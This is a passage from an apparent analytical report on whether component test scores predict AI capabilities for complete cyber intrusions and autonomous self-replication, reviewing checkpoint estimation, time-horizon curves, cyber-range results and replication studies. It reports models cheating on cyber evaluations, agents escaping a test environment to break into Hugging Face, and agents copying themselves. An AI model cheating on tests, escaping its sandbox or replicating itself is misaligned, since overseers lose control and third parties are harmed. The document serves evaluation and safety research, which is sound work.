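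If an agent completes a task once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator needs 10,000 runs on average to see one success. But if the task has four checkpoints and the agent reaches each one from the previous point one time in ten, about ten runs per checkpoint will usually show some progress, and the evaluator can multiply the four rates to estimate the chance of full success. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method of this kind in 2024. Engineers have long used a similar technique, subset simulation, to estimate the chance that a structure will fail.

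Højmark and colleagues tested how well the multiplied rates predict full success. They chose ten harmless tasks, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The tasks required an agent to use a command line, run Python code and solve logic or mathematics problems. They were highly sequential, which should have suited the method. Most runs used GPT-4o, but some on the easier tasks used the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers ran each task 100 times in full and 100 times from each checkpoint, then compared the results under two ways of grading.

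Under the strict grading, a full run succeeded only if the agent gave the right answer at every checkpoint, in the prescribed order, and at the end. The true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5 per cent confidence interval for only one of the ten tasks. Under the second grading, only the final answer counted. The true rate then fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it because agents were reaching the right answer without passing every checkpoint in order. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to be worse on realistic work, such as finding the faults in a large program, which has several sensible starting points.

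An attacker's success depends on the outcome, so the second grading is the relevant one for the panel. It is a reason to think the product of the ten scores is too low. But the experiment leaves out an error that can make the product too high. Højmark and colleagues started each checkpoint run from a state the agent had reached in an earlier successful run. Other evaluators, including those in the panel's example, start the model from a correct solution written by a person, which may be tidier than anything the model would produce. The panel's estimate is therefore subject to both errors, and nothing in the file shows which is larger.

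Small samples can also make the estimate much too low. If the model fails all ten runs at one checkpoint, the product is zero regardless of its scores at the others. But a model with a true success rate of 26 per cent at that checkpoint would fail all ten runs about one time in twenty. If it succeeds 95 per cent of the time at each of the other nine checkpoints, its true chance of full success is about 16 per cent, even though the estimate is zero.

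When an agent cannot get past a checkpoint, evaluators can have an expert help it. In the expert best-of-N method, the model proposes several continuations at each point, ranked by the probability it assigns them, and the expert picks the first one that looks useful. For each choice, the evaluator multiplies the estimated chance that the model would have succeeded alone by 1/(i(i + 1)), where i is the rank of the chosen continuation, so heavier reliance on the expert lowers the estimate. Even when the expert takes the model's first suggestion, the factor is one half. After ten such choices the estimate is below one in a thousand, though the model might well have made all ten unaided. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates had little correlation with the true success rates and were always too low. They judge the method unreliable for decisions about safety, and a panel should not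 take a low estimate from it as reassurance.

### Time horizons and a constant failure rate

Evaluators can also measure how success falls as tasks get longer, without listing the steps. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts it would succeed half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it would succeed 80 per cent of the time. If the panel knew how long an expert would need for the intrusion, it could in principle read the model's chance of success from a curve of success rate against task length.

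Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple curve. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has come. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2<sup>−t/T<sub>50</sub></sup>,

where T<sub>50</sub> is the 50 per cent horizon and works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. This is the independence shortcut again, with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of all two-day tasks. If the model were right, it would also suggest that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

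The model predicts that the 80 per cent horizon will be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The prediction fits Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. Using its original task suite, METR estimated an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09.

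Chance may explain some of the gap, but it would not push most of the models in the same direction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones across the models it covers, while a constant failure rate predicts a factor of only three. The individual estimates are imprecise, however. METR (2026) said in a January note that its error bars had historically covered about a factor of two in each direction and were wider for Opus 4.5, whose true 50 per cent horizon might be 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

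One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as GPT-5's results show. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate within each task, but its half-life is 30 minutes on 40 per cent of tasks and 18 hours on the rest. Its average success falls below 80 per cent at a task length of 28 minutes because of the hard tasks, but stays above 50 per cent until about 4 hours 46 minutes because of the easy ones. The ratio of these two lengths is 0.10, almost the same as for Opus 4.5, even though the constant-rate model holds for each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote.

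Agents may also become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter to the constant-rate model. The risk of failure falls over the course of a task if the shape is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found shapes below 1 for every model, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and a shape of about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He put the typical shape for AI agents at about 0.6, which would make the ratio of the two horizons 0.15. A ratio of 0.09 for Opus 4.5 would require a shape of about 0.48, but its estimated shape was close to that of other agents, which Ord found puzzling.

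Which explanation is right matters to the panel because it affects how to interpret a half-finished intrusion. If the risk of failure falls during a task, a model that has got halfway through is more likely to finish than its average score suggests. If tasks only differ in difficulty, getting halfway mainly shows that this intrusion is one of the easier ones for that model.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success rate against task length cannot establish how the risk of failure changes within each task. For the type of curve METR fits, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce the same curve whenever the 80 per cent horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. When the ratio is below a quarter, as it is for Opus 4.5, the risk within each task could be constant, falling or rising.

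Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task, because the task's difficulty stays the same. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a similar two-hour task. If it succeeds in both shorter runs more often than in the longer one, the risk rises during a task, and if less often, the risk falls. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling risk for any model. In METR's first release of data, Zhao found signs of a rising risk for the five leading models. In the second release, those signs disappeared for the leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed.

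These findings depend on assumptions that evaluators cannot check with the data, including that runs of a task are independent and that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. Even an apparent rise could mean only that difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than human working time. To settle this, evaluators would have to test agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

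METR's way of fitting the curve also widened the gap. Its curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80 per cent horizon and raises the 50 per cent one. In a March note, METR (2026) tried replacing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model was now credited with more successes.

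Errors in the human times have a similar effect on the most capable models. METR estimates that a fifth of individual timings are wrong by more than about a factor of three. A mistake in the fitting procedure made the curves even shallower until METR corrected it on 3 March 2026, and METR published its original figures for Opus 4.5 before the correction.

The 80 per cent horizon therefore depends heavily on how it is calculated. Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the data to allow for differences in task difficulty. It estimates the latest model's 80 per cent horizon at about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length and about 5 minutes for a task picked at random. Someone involved in METR's work replied that METR's own figure is 42 minutes for Opus 4.5, which they believed was the same model.

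For a halt finding, the low-success end of the curve matters more, because an attacker who can try again does not need to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Suppose an expert would need 40 hours for the panel's intrusion and the model has Opus 4.5's original horizons. A constant failure rate gives the model a 0.3 per cent chance of success. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 gives 8 per cent, and the type of curve METR uses, drawn through both published horizons, gives 22 per cent. All three figures are extrapolations, because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

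Thirty failed runs would be unsurprising if the model's true chance of success were 0.3 per cent, but very unlikely if it were 22 per cent in every run of this intrusion. However, 22 per cent would be an average over all intrusions of that length. The model might complete some of them nearly every time and others never, and thirty runs against one network can show only which kind that intrusion is.

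## Checking component scores against complete cyber intrusions

Evaluators can best check such estimates for cyber intrusion, because a simulated network lets them run the complete attack as well as its parts. Several groups published both kinds of result in 2026, some for the same models.

### Three-stage attacks in RangeBench

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds cyber ranges automatically, and RangeBench, a benchmark of 1,148 ranges made with it. In each range an agent must take over three machines in order, because it can reach the second only from the first and the third only from the second. Each machine runs software with a publicly known flaw. The benchmark has 287 different chains of flaws, and each chain appears in four networks that differ in how many irrelevant machines they contain.

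Four models each made one attempt at every range, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did best, compromising the first machine in 73.8 per cent of runs, the first two in 64.2 per cent and all three in 55.7 per cent.

Suppose a panel knew only the first of these figures, 73.8 per cent, and assumed that each later stage was as hard as the first and independent of it. It would cube that figure and predict full success in 40 per cent of runs. The table shows the same comparison for all four models.

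| Model | Took the first machine | Cube of that rate | Took all three | Took all three with almost no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 40% | 55.7% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 25% | 41.2% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 19% | 36.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 9% | 23.5% | 4.5% |

The prediction is too low for every model, by a factor of 1.4 for Kimi-K3 and 2.7 for GPT-5.6-Luna. Jiang and colleagues stress how many attacks stalled after a good start. Of the runs that took the first machine, between 24.5 per cent (Kimi-K3) and 47.0 per cent (GPT-5.6-Luna) failed to take all three. Those failure rates are high, but they are lower than the 46 and 80 per cent that assuming independence would have predicted.

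Kimi-K3 took the second machine in 87 per cent of the runs in which it took the first, and the third in 87 per cent of the runs in which it took the second. One simple explanation is that 15 per cent of runs were hopeless from the start and the model completed each stage 87 per cent of the time in the rest. It would then take the first machine in 74 per cent of runs and all three in 56 per cent, as it did. Cubing the entry rate can count the same failure three times, because the cause may apply at every stage. The model may refuse to attack anything, which Jiang and colleagues counted as a failure, or it may give up early. Half of GPT-5.6-Luna's runs ended within 28 minutes although fewer than a quarter succeeded, so it often stopped with time to spare.

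The later flaws may also have been easier for the models than the first ones. Separating the two explanations would have required starting agents from a standard foothold at each stage, which Jiang and colleagues did not do. They also put a conservative margin of 8 percentage points on each model's overall success rate, because four versions of one chain are not independent tests. GPT-5.6-Luna's gap remains if the same margin is applied to its entry rate. The top of its entry range, 52.3 per cent, gives only 14 per cent when cubed, which is below the 15.5 per cent at the bottom of its range for full success. The ranges overlap for the other three models.

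### What the evaluator supplies

In the runs for the first three columns, the agent received a map of the network, the software and known flaw on each target, and any credentials it would need. Component tasks supply much the same information. Jiang and colleagues also ran every range giving the agent only the first machine's address and the objective, and the full success rate fell to the figures in the last column. Restoring the map made little difference (Kimi-K3 rose from 15.4 to 20.1 per cent), so most of the drop came from withholding the list of targets, flaws and credentials.

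As the previous section showed, one error makes the panel's product too low and another makes it too high, and the panel could not tell which was larger. On RangeBench, the error that makes it too high was larger. Multiplying understated the models' results by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, but supplying the information had raised those results by a factor of 3.6 to 5.2. The cube of the entry rate therefore overstates what each model did without the information by a factor of about 2 to 2.6. Both errors could be larger in a ten-step attack, so the panel cannot simply halve its own estimate, but it now has reason to suspect the estimate is too high.

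Withholding the information hurt Kimi-K3 more after it had taken its first machine than before. In the recorded runs that Jiang and colleagues kept, the model took at least one machine 74 per cent of the time when it had full information, and it finished in three-quarters of those runs. Without the information, it took at least one machine 46 per cent of the time and finished in only a third of those runs. This makes sense if the model has to work out again, for each new machine, what is there and which weakness to use. Some of the difference may come from memory, since the list names public flaws that the models could have seen in training.

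Clutter had a smaller effect. Increasing the number of visible machines from about 7 to about 50 lowered every model's success rate by roughly 10 percentage points and raised the number of tool calls by at least half. In the largest networks, three of the models had median run times of 57 to 64 minutes, including delays outside the agent's control. The one-hour limit therefore probably ended some attacks that an attacker with more time would have finished.

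### Whether the parts fit together

To make the ranges, Jiang and colleagues first had an AI agent try to exploit 257 flaws separately, and it succeeded with 239. Their software then combined those 239 into 1,840 candidate ranges, each a chain in which every flaw appeared to give the attacker what the next one required. An agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted every range with written instructions for exploiting each flaw. It completed 62.4 per cent of the ranges and failed on the rest, even though an agent had already exploited every flaw in them separately.

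Some flaws can't be chained because one doesn't give the intruder the access the next step requires. For example, a flaw that lets an intruder read files doesn't help if the next step requires running commands. Other chains fail because a network rule blocks a connection that the exploit depends on, or because the captured machine lacks a necessary tool. When Jiang and colleagues combined flaws at random, the agent completed 4 per cent of 200 chains, compared with 60 per cent of another 200 when they checked both kinds of dependency beforehand.

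The figure of 62.4 per cent does not measure how many chains were possible. Kimi-K3 later completed 12 of 150 chains that the first agent had failed. In the sample of 200 carefully assembled chains, the agent completed only 89 on its first attempt and another 31 after a diagnosis of what had gone wrong, which suggests that the agent, rather than the network, caused many of the failures.

For the panel, this adds a condition to the checklist for a jointly sufficient set of tasks. Each task must give the attacker something to use in the next one. An evaluator who collects ten good tests from ten sources has probably not tested a route. Because of the validation step, RangeBench also contains only networks that an AI agent has broken into when given instructions. An ordinary company's network might have as many flaws but no path connecting them, in which case the models' success rates would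 be lower.

### Component tests that stop distinguishing models

AISI has run both kinds of test since before any model could finish a range. Its component tasks are capture-the-flag challenges at four levels of difficulty. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first completed run, in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

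An average of 16 out of 32 steps is a poor guide to the chance of completing an intrusion. If all the steps were equally hard, that average would correspond to a success rate of about 95 per cent per step, and about one run in five would reach the end. None of Opus 4.6's ten runs did. Chance alone would produce ten incomplete runs about one time in eleven. A few unusually hard steps would also explain the result, and other results suggest this explanation. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

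Mythos Preview solved expert-level component tasks 73 per cent of the time, but it failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI noted that the model had got stuck at an earlier step, in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure does not show how skilled it is with industrial systems.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. This checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few runs, luck could explain the rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones, but it is unlikely to explain the completion of Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before.

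By then the component tasks could barely measure further improvement. AISI's suite had six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. It did so even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), a fortieth of what it had on the ranges. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. Both models still failed many of their range runs. Some component successes may also reflect cheating. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, five models cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs in AISI's cyber tests, which AISI says could make scores overstate ability.

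Models with equal component scores can also differ on complete attacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on component tasks at all four levels of difficulty but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the range The Last Ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on component tasks but fell below a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the range. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and it could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. Still, component scores alone would have made both models seem closer to the full capability than they were.

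The opposite also happened when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested Kimi K3 jointly with AISI. One benchmark asked the model to turn 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser into working exploits. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, which the most capable models managed in about 20 of the 41 cases. Yet it finished The Last Ones in one of ten runs. Evidently, completing that range does not require writing a browser exploit.

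*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a testing company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, shows a larger improvement between two OpenAI models on multi-stage scenarios than on single-skill challenges. On the single-skill challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 per cent in network attack and 85 per cent in finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent in both. In evasion, they scored 51 and 52 per cent respectively. On ten multi-stage scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A component score of 94 per cent can rise by only six points, however much better the next model is at putting the components together.

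AISI found a still larger difference on its hardest range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes the target as a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had already placed GPT-6 Astra at the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. Irregular's single-skill scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave no reason to expect that the first would always fail and the second would always succeed.

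| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
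| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

### How much warning the components gave

*Lead time* is the time between the first strong component results and the first full success. According to AISI, no model could complete an expert-level component task before April 2025, and Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026. The lead time was about a year, counting from the first expert task any model solved.

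The warning time shrinks quickly if the panel waits for stronger evidence. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the model completed half the steps of The Last Ones on average, so a threshold set at half the steps would have given about two months' warning before the first complete attack. A threshold set at 73 per cent of expert tasks might have given no warning, because the model that reached that score also completed The Last Ones.

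Extrapolating from time horizons would have been worse. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete with 80 per cent reliability cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The Last Ones takes an expert 20 hours, which is 75 times as long, or a little over six doublings. At one doubling every 4.7 months, AISI's estimate of the trend in February, a panel would have expected models to complete an attack of that length after about 29 months. Mythos Preview did so after six. Progress was faster than the trend, but much of the discrepancy comes from how the horizon is measured. The horizon assumes 80 per cent reliability and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, whereas the range allowed 100 million tokens and one success was enough to show the capability. An alert threshold should use the conditions under which an attacker would first succeed, with a large token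 budget and a low success rate.

Evaluators also lose time building the tests. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. If models go from completing half an attack to completing a whole one in two months, a government that waits for the warning before it starts building a harder range will finish too late. AISI never observed a period of partial success on the hardened network, which the panel would want to use as a warning.

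All these intervals are for one capability in one period of fast progress, and most come from one institute's tests. They suggest that an expert panel should plan for months of warning in cyber, perhaps as few as two, but they are too limited to support a more exact figure.

### Carrying a calibration from one model to the next

RangeBench casts doubt on whether component scores are biased in a consistent way. On the same ranges, with the same tools and time limit, the correction from the cubed entry rate to full success was 1.4 for Kimi-K3 and 2.7 for GPT-5.6-Luna. If the bias were consistent, the panel could measure it on models that have taken both kinds of test and correct the estimate for a new model that has taken only component tests.

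In August 2026, Shao, Fang and colleagues found in *Beyond End-to-End Success* that a correction can also go out of date. Their main task tests whether agents remember what they have found. An agent must discover a generated value on a small network, carry out a series of other actions, and then use the value to reach the final result. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 5 of 15 runs, mostly because it failed to discover the value, not because it forgot it. Checkpoints showed that it discovered the value in only 6 runs and completed 5 of those. In failed runs that the researchers read, it kept trying to log in to a remote-access service instead of looking at the web services, which would have led it to the value.

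Shao and colleagues tested this explanation on 92 fresh versions of the task. For each version, the agent received a hint about which services used which protocol in one run, and an uninformative message of the same length in a matched run. In the 87 usable pairs, the hint raised the share of runs that discovered the value from 65.5 to 95.4 per cent, and the share that fully succeeded from 64.4 to 94.3 per cent. Across all conditions, 97.6 per cent of runs that discovered the value went on to finish the task. For this model, a component test of discovery would have predicted full success almost perfectly.

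A repeat of the experiment on a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, used the same task and messages. The model discovered the value in 98.9 per cent of runs with the empty message and 79.1 per cent with the hint. After discovering the value, it finished the task 36.1 per cent of the time.

If a panel had measured discovery on the newer model and assumed that the older model's 97.6 per cent success rate for everything after discovery still held, it would have predicted full success in 96.5 per cent of the runs without the hint. The observed rate was 44.0 per cent, less than half the prediction. This was lower than the older model's rate, even though the newer model was much better at discovery, the step that had held the older model back.

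Shao and colleagues could not explain this result. The test setup may be partly responsible, because they limited every response to 1,024 tokens and a limit that suits one model can hamper another. They did not investigate this possibility. Their task is artificial, and they tested the hint on two models from a single developer. The experiment therefore shows that a calibration can fail badly between model generations, but not how often this happens.

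The two OpenAI models show that the error can go the other way. A panel that used GPT-5.6 Sol's results to predict 27 per cent on multi-stage scenarios from component scores in the eighties and nineties would have underestimated GPT-6 Astra, which scored 59 per cent. So each new model needs some complete runs, or at least runs that join several stages, before the panel estimates its probability of success. AISI's results for two versions of Mythos Preview suggest that a substantially retrained model needs them too. To limit the expense, evaluators could skip the complete runs when a model cannot pass a step that every route requires, since it would fail those runs too.

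### From simulated to real networks

Even a complete run on a range is a proxy for an attack on a company. In The Last Ones, the attacker starts inside the network, the designers have built in a route, and there are no defenders or penalties for setting off alarms. For these reasons, AISI concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to, and declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

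Zero Energy removes some of these weaknesses. Its machines ran automated protection software, and administrators' accounts had extra safeguards. The agents had to devise their own techniques by forming hypotheses and testing them with experiments, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Successful attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives their median cost as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 15.4 hours, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which took 42.6 hours.

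But several things made the attack easier than it would have been against a real company with the same design:

- There was no security team, human or automated, to respond to an alert.
- AISI had to turn off one of the Windows protections for passwords because it did not work properly in the simulation.
- A misconfigured router let the agents reach internal services that they should have had to break into first.
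- AISI had disabled the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions of the models.

The router's fault matters most when comparing component tasks with complete intrusions, because it gave the agents the result of the first stage, as an evaluator does in a component task. Zero Energy therefore tested nearly everything after the initial break-in, although its name suggests a complete intrusion. In the next version, AISI plans to test agents starting both outside and inside the network.

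The missing security team matters most for the panel, because its halt condition specifies a defended network. Evasion is also the only skill in Irregular's component tests that did not improve between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and its score of about 52 per cent was far below the others. AISI's ranges hardly test evasion, so a model could go from never completing Zero Energy to always completing it without becoming any harder for a competent security team to catch. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a similar caution from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

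Other omissions make the ranges harder than real targets. The same agency observed that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, because it had no employees to deceive and none of the old, neglected equipment that large organisations accumulate. Real attackers can also step in where the model is weak. AISI expects that a person steering the agent could improve on these results, but it did not measure by how much. A model that fails two of the panel's ten steps may be enough for a criminal who can do those two himself, although that would not meet a halt condition about systems acting alone.

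In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their test environment and carried out a complete intrusion into another organisation's working network, without a person directing them. Booz Allen is an American defence consultancy that sells cyber services, so it has some interest in making the threat sound urgent, and its account is brief. The intrusion came three months after the first complete run on The Last Ones and about fifteen months after the first expert-level component success. AISI describes its own incident, in which agents acted against real people outside the test, as one of several across the sector.

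The intrusion provides evidence that no cyber range can, because nobody had designed the target so that a model could succeed. One success on a working network is stronger evidence than a long series of inferences from component scores. But it is a single event, and nobody knows how many comparable companies the same agents would have failed to enter, so the panel could not use it to estimate a success rate or calibrate the component tests.

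A complete intrusion does not automatically meet the panel's halt condition either. The panel would need the logs from both companies to establish how much of the network the agents controlled, whether anyone was trying to stop them, and whether the testers had given them anything an outside attacker would have lacked. If the intrusion met the condition, the panel would no longer need that system's component scores for its finding, but it would still need component scores for every other developer's models, none of which had broken into Hugging Face.

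## Checking component scores against autonomous replication

For cyber intrusion, a panel can compare component scores with complete runs in a simulated network. It cannot do this for autonomous replication, because a complete test would require an AI system to support itself and spread on the open internet, which no responsible evaluator would allow. The evidence therefore consists of component tasks and a few demonstrations that combine some of them.

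### METR's definition and its first tests

METR researchers supplied the usual definition. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, call the capability "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

- earn money, legally or through crime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
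- install its supporting software and its weights (the numbers that hold what a model learned in training) on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice that a strategy is failing and try a different one.

Kinniment and colleagues' definition does not require the system to steal its own weights from its developer, because somebody else might leak or steal them. Whoever held the weights could also fine-tune the model to make it better at replicating. If the definition required theft, a model that could do everything else would count as incapable only because its developer had good security, even though a single leak would let it replicate.

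The pilot study tested four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. Each attempted 12 tasks once, and nine of the 48 runs succeeded. All four agents found a password on a computer, and at least one agent completed each of three other tasks: making a phone call, looking up a figure on Wikipedia and listing the day's most-read news articles. None completed any of the other eight, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing a small language model on a rented server and tricking a student (who had consented) into giving up a password.

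Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks they thought were easier than replication, and were fairly confident that a system able to replicate in the real world would solve most or all of them. The agents' failure on eight of the twelve tasks was therefore good evidence that they could not replicate. Passing all twelve would have been much weaker evidence that they could, because no task required an agent to earn money and the testers in most cases supplied the accounts an agent needed. They did so because agents often failed to open their own. By the earlier checklist, the tasks were close to necessary for the capability but not jointly sufficient.

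The agents were also bad at recovering from mistakes. More than half of one agent's failures ended with it repeating the same actions. Another agent, whose task was to make its software restart after a crash, issued a command that would have shut the agent down if its software had been running on that machine.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the four agents were far from able to replicate, but they did not extend this conclusion to the next generation of models. They expected better supporting software and fine-tuning to help. Fine-tuning may already have helped, since the released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more of the tasks than an earlier version.

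### Component scores since 2023

Later models did much better on tests of this kind. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on 20 component tests for replication, including passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 per cent, but by the summer of 2025 two models had rates above 60 per cent.

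The AI Security Institute still thought models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Its tests are simplified versions of the real actions, and outside a laboratory a system would have to complete several of these actions in sequence while staying undetected. The leading models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. The institute cautioned that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate.

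An average score hides this unevenness. Suppose replication has four stages that succeed or fail independently. A model that completes each stage 60 per cent of the time completes all four 13 per cent of the time. Another model might complete two stages 95 per cent of the time and the other two 25 per cent. Its average is also 60 per cent, but it completes all four less than 6 per cent of the time. A panel should therefore ask for the score at each stage.

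The 11 tests also cover obtaining a model's weights, which METR's definition leaves out. A model that fails only at obtaining weights would get a lower score from AISI, but that failure would not reassure anyone worried about leaked weights.

### The Fudan claim

A year before AISI published that judgement, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems could already replicate. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*) told two openly available models to make a running copy of themselves on the local device. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in nine. A trial counted as a success only if the copy worked as the original did and could keep running without it.

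The agents had no human help during the trials, and they overcame some real obstacles. One found that three standard tools were missing and wrote a replacement. Another, in a failed trial, shut down the program running its own model, which ended its run. But the researchers had supplied the machine, the processors and a folder containing the weights and the software, including scripts for starting the model. They ran the first experiments on two computers on a local network, then moved the repeat trials to a single isolated machine for safety.

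A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 systems on a harder version of the task. Each had to copy itself into a separate virtual machine that lacked some of the necessary software. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded seven times, but ten trials are too few to show that the other 21 can't do it.

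The first milestone in this test was "resource acquisition", which sounds like the second part of METR's definition, but the agent did not have to find, pay for or break into anything. Its instructions included an address and valid credentials, and a server then provided a machine with a suitable processor.

Pan and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations did not elicit everything models could do. OpenAI and Google had reported that their models could complete only a few of the component tasks, yet weaker models succeeded in the Fudan test with general-purpose supporting software. Weak elicitation is a plausible explanation, but the tasks had also changed. The companies' tests asked agents to install a different, smaller model and to handle things like a cloud service or a Bitcoin wallet. Running OpenAI's o1 through the Fudan test would have helped to separate the two explanations, but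 the researchers could not do this because OpenAI had not released the weights that o1 would have needed to copy.

The larger disagreement is over what counts as replication. Pan and colleagues defined it as making a working, separate copy. They acknowledged that other researchers also require the system to earn money and obtain processors, but left those requirements to future work. They had shown half of the third part of METR's definition (installing a copy, but not improving it) and some of the fourth.

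A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), treats the 2025 Fudan study as weak evidence for autonomous replication and AISI's paper on its component tests as weak evidence against it. It adds that neither shows sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles.

The two sets of results conflict most sharply over copying. In 2025, AISI found that the leading models struggled to copy themselves onto new machines, although Fudan's older and smaller models had completed a task with the same name in up to nine out of ten trials. Fudan's test was probably easier. Its agents had either access to the machine from the start or valid credentials for it, they had scripts for starting the model, and nobody tried to stop them. A panel that compared only component names would think one group had made a mistake.

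### Palisade's demonstration

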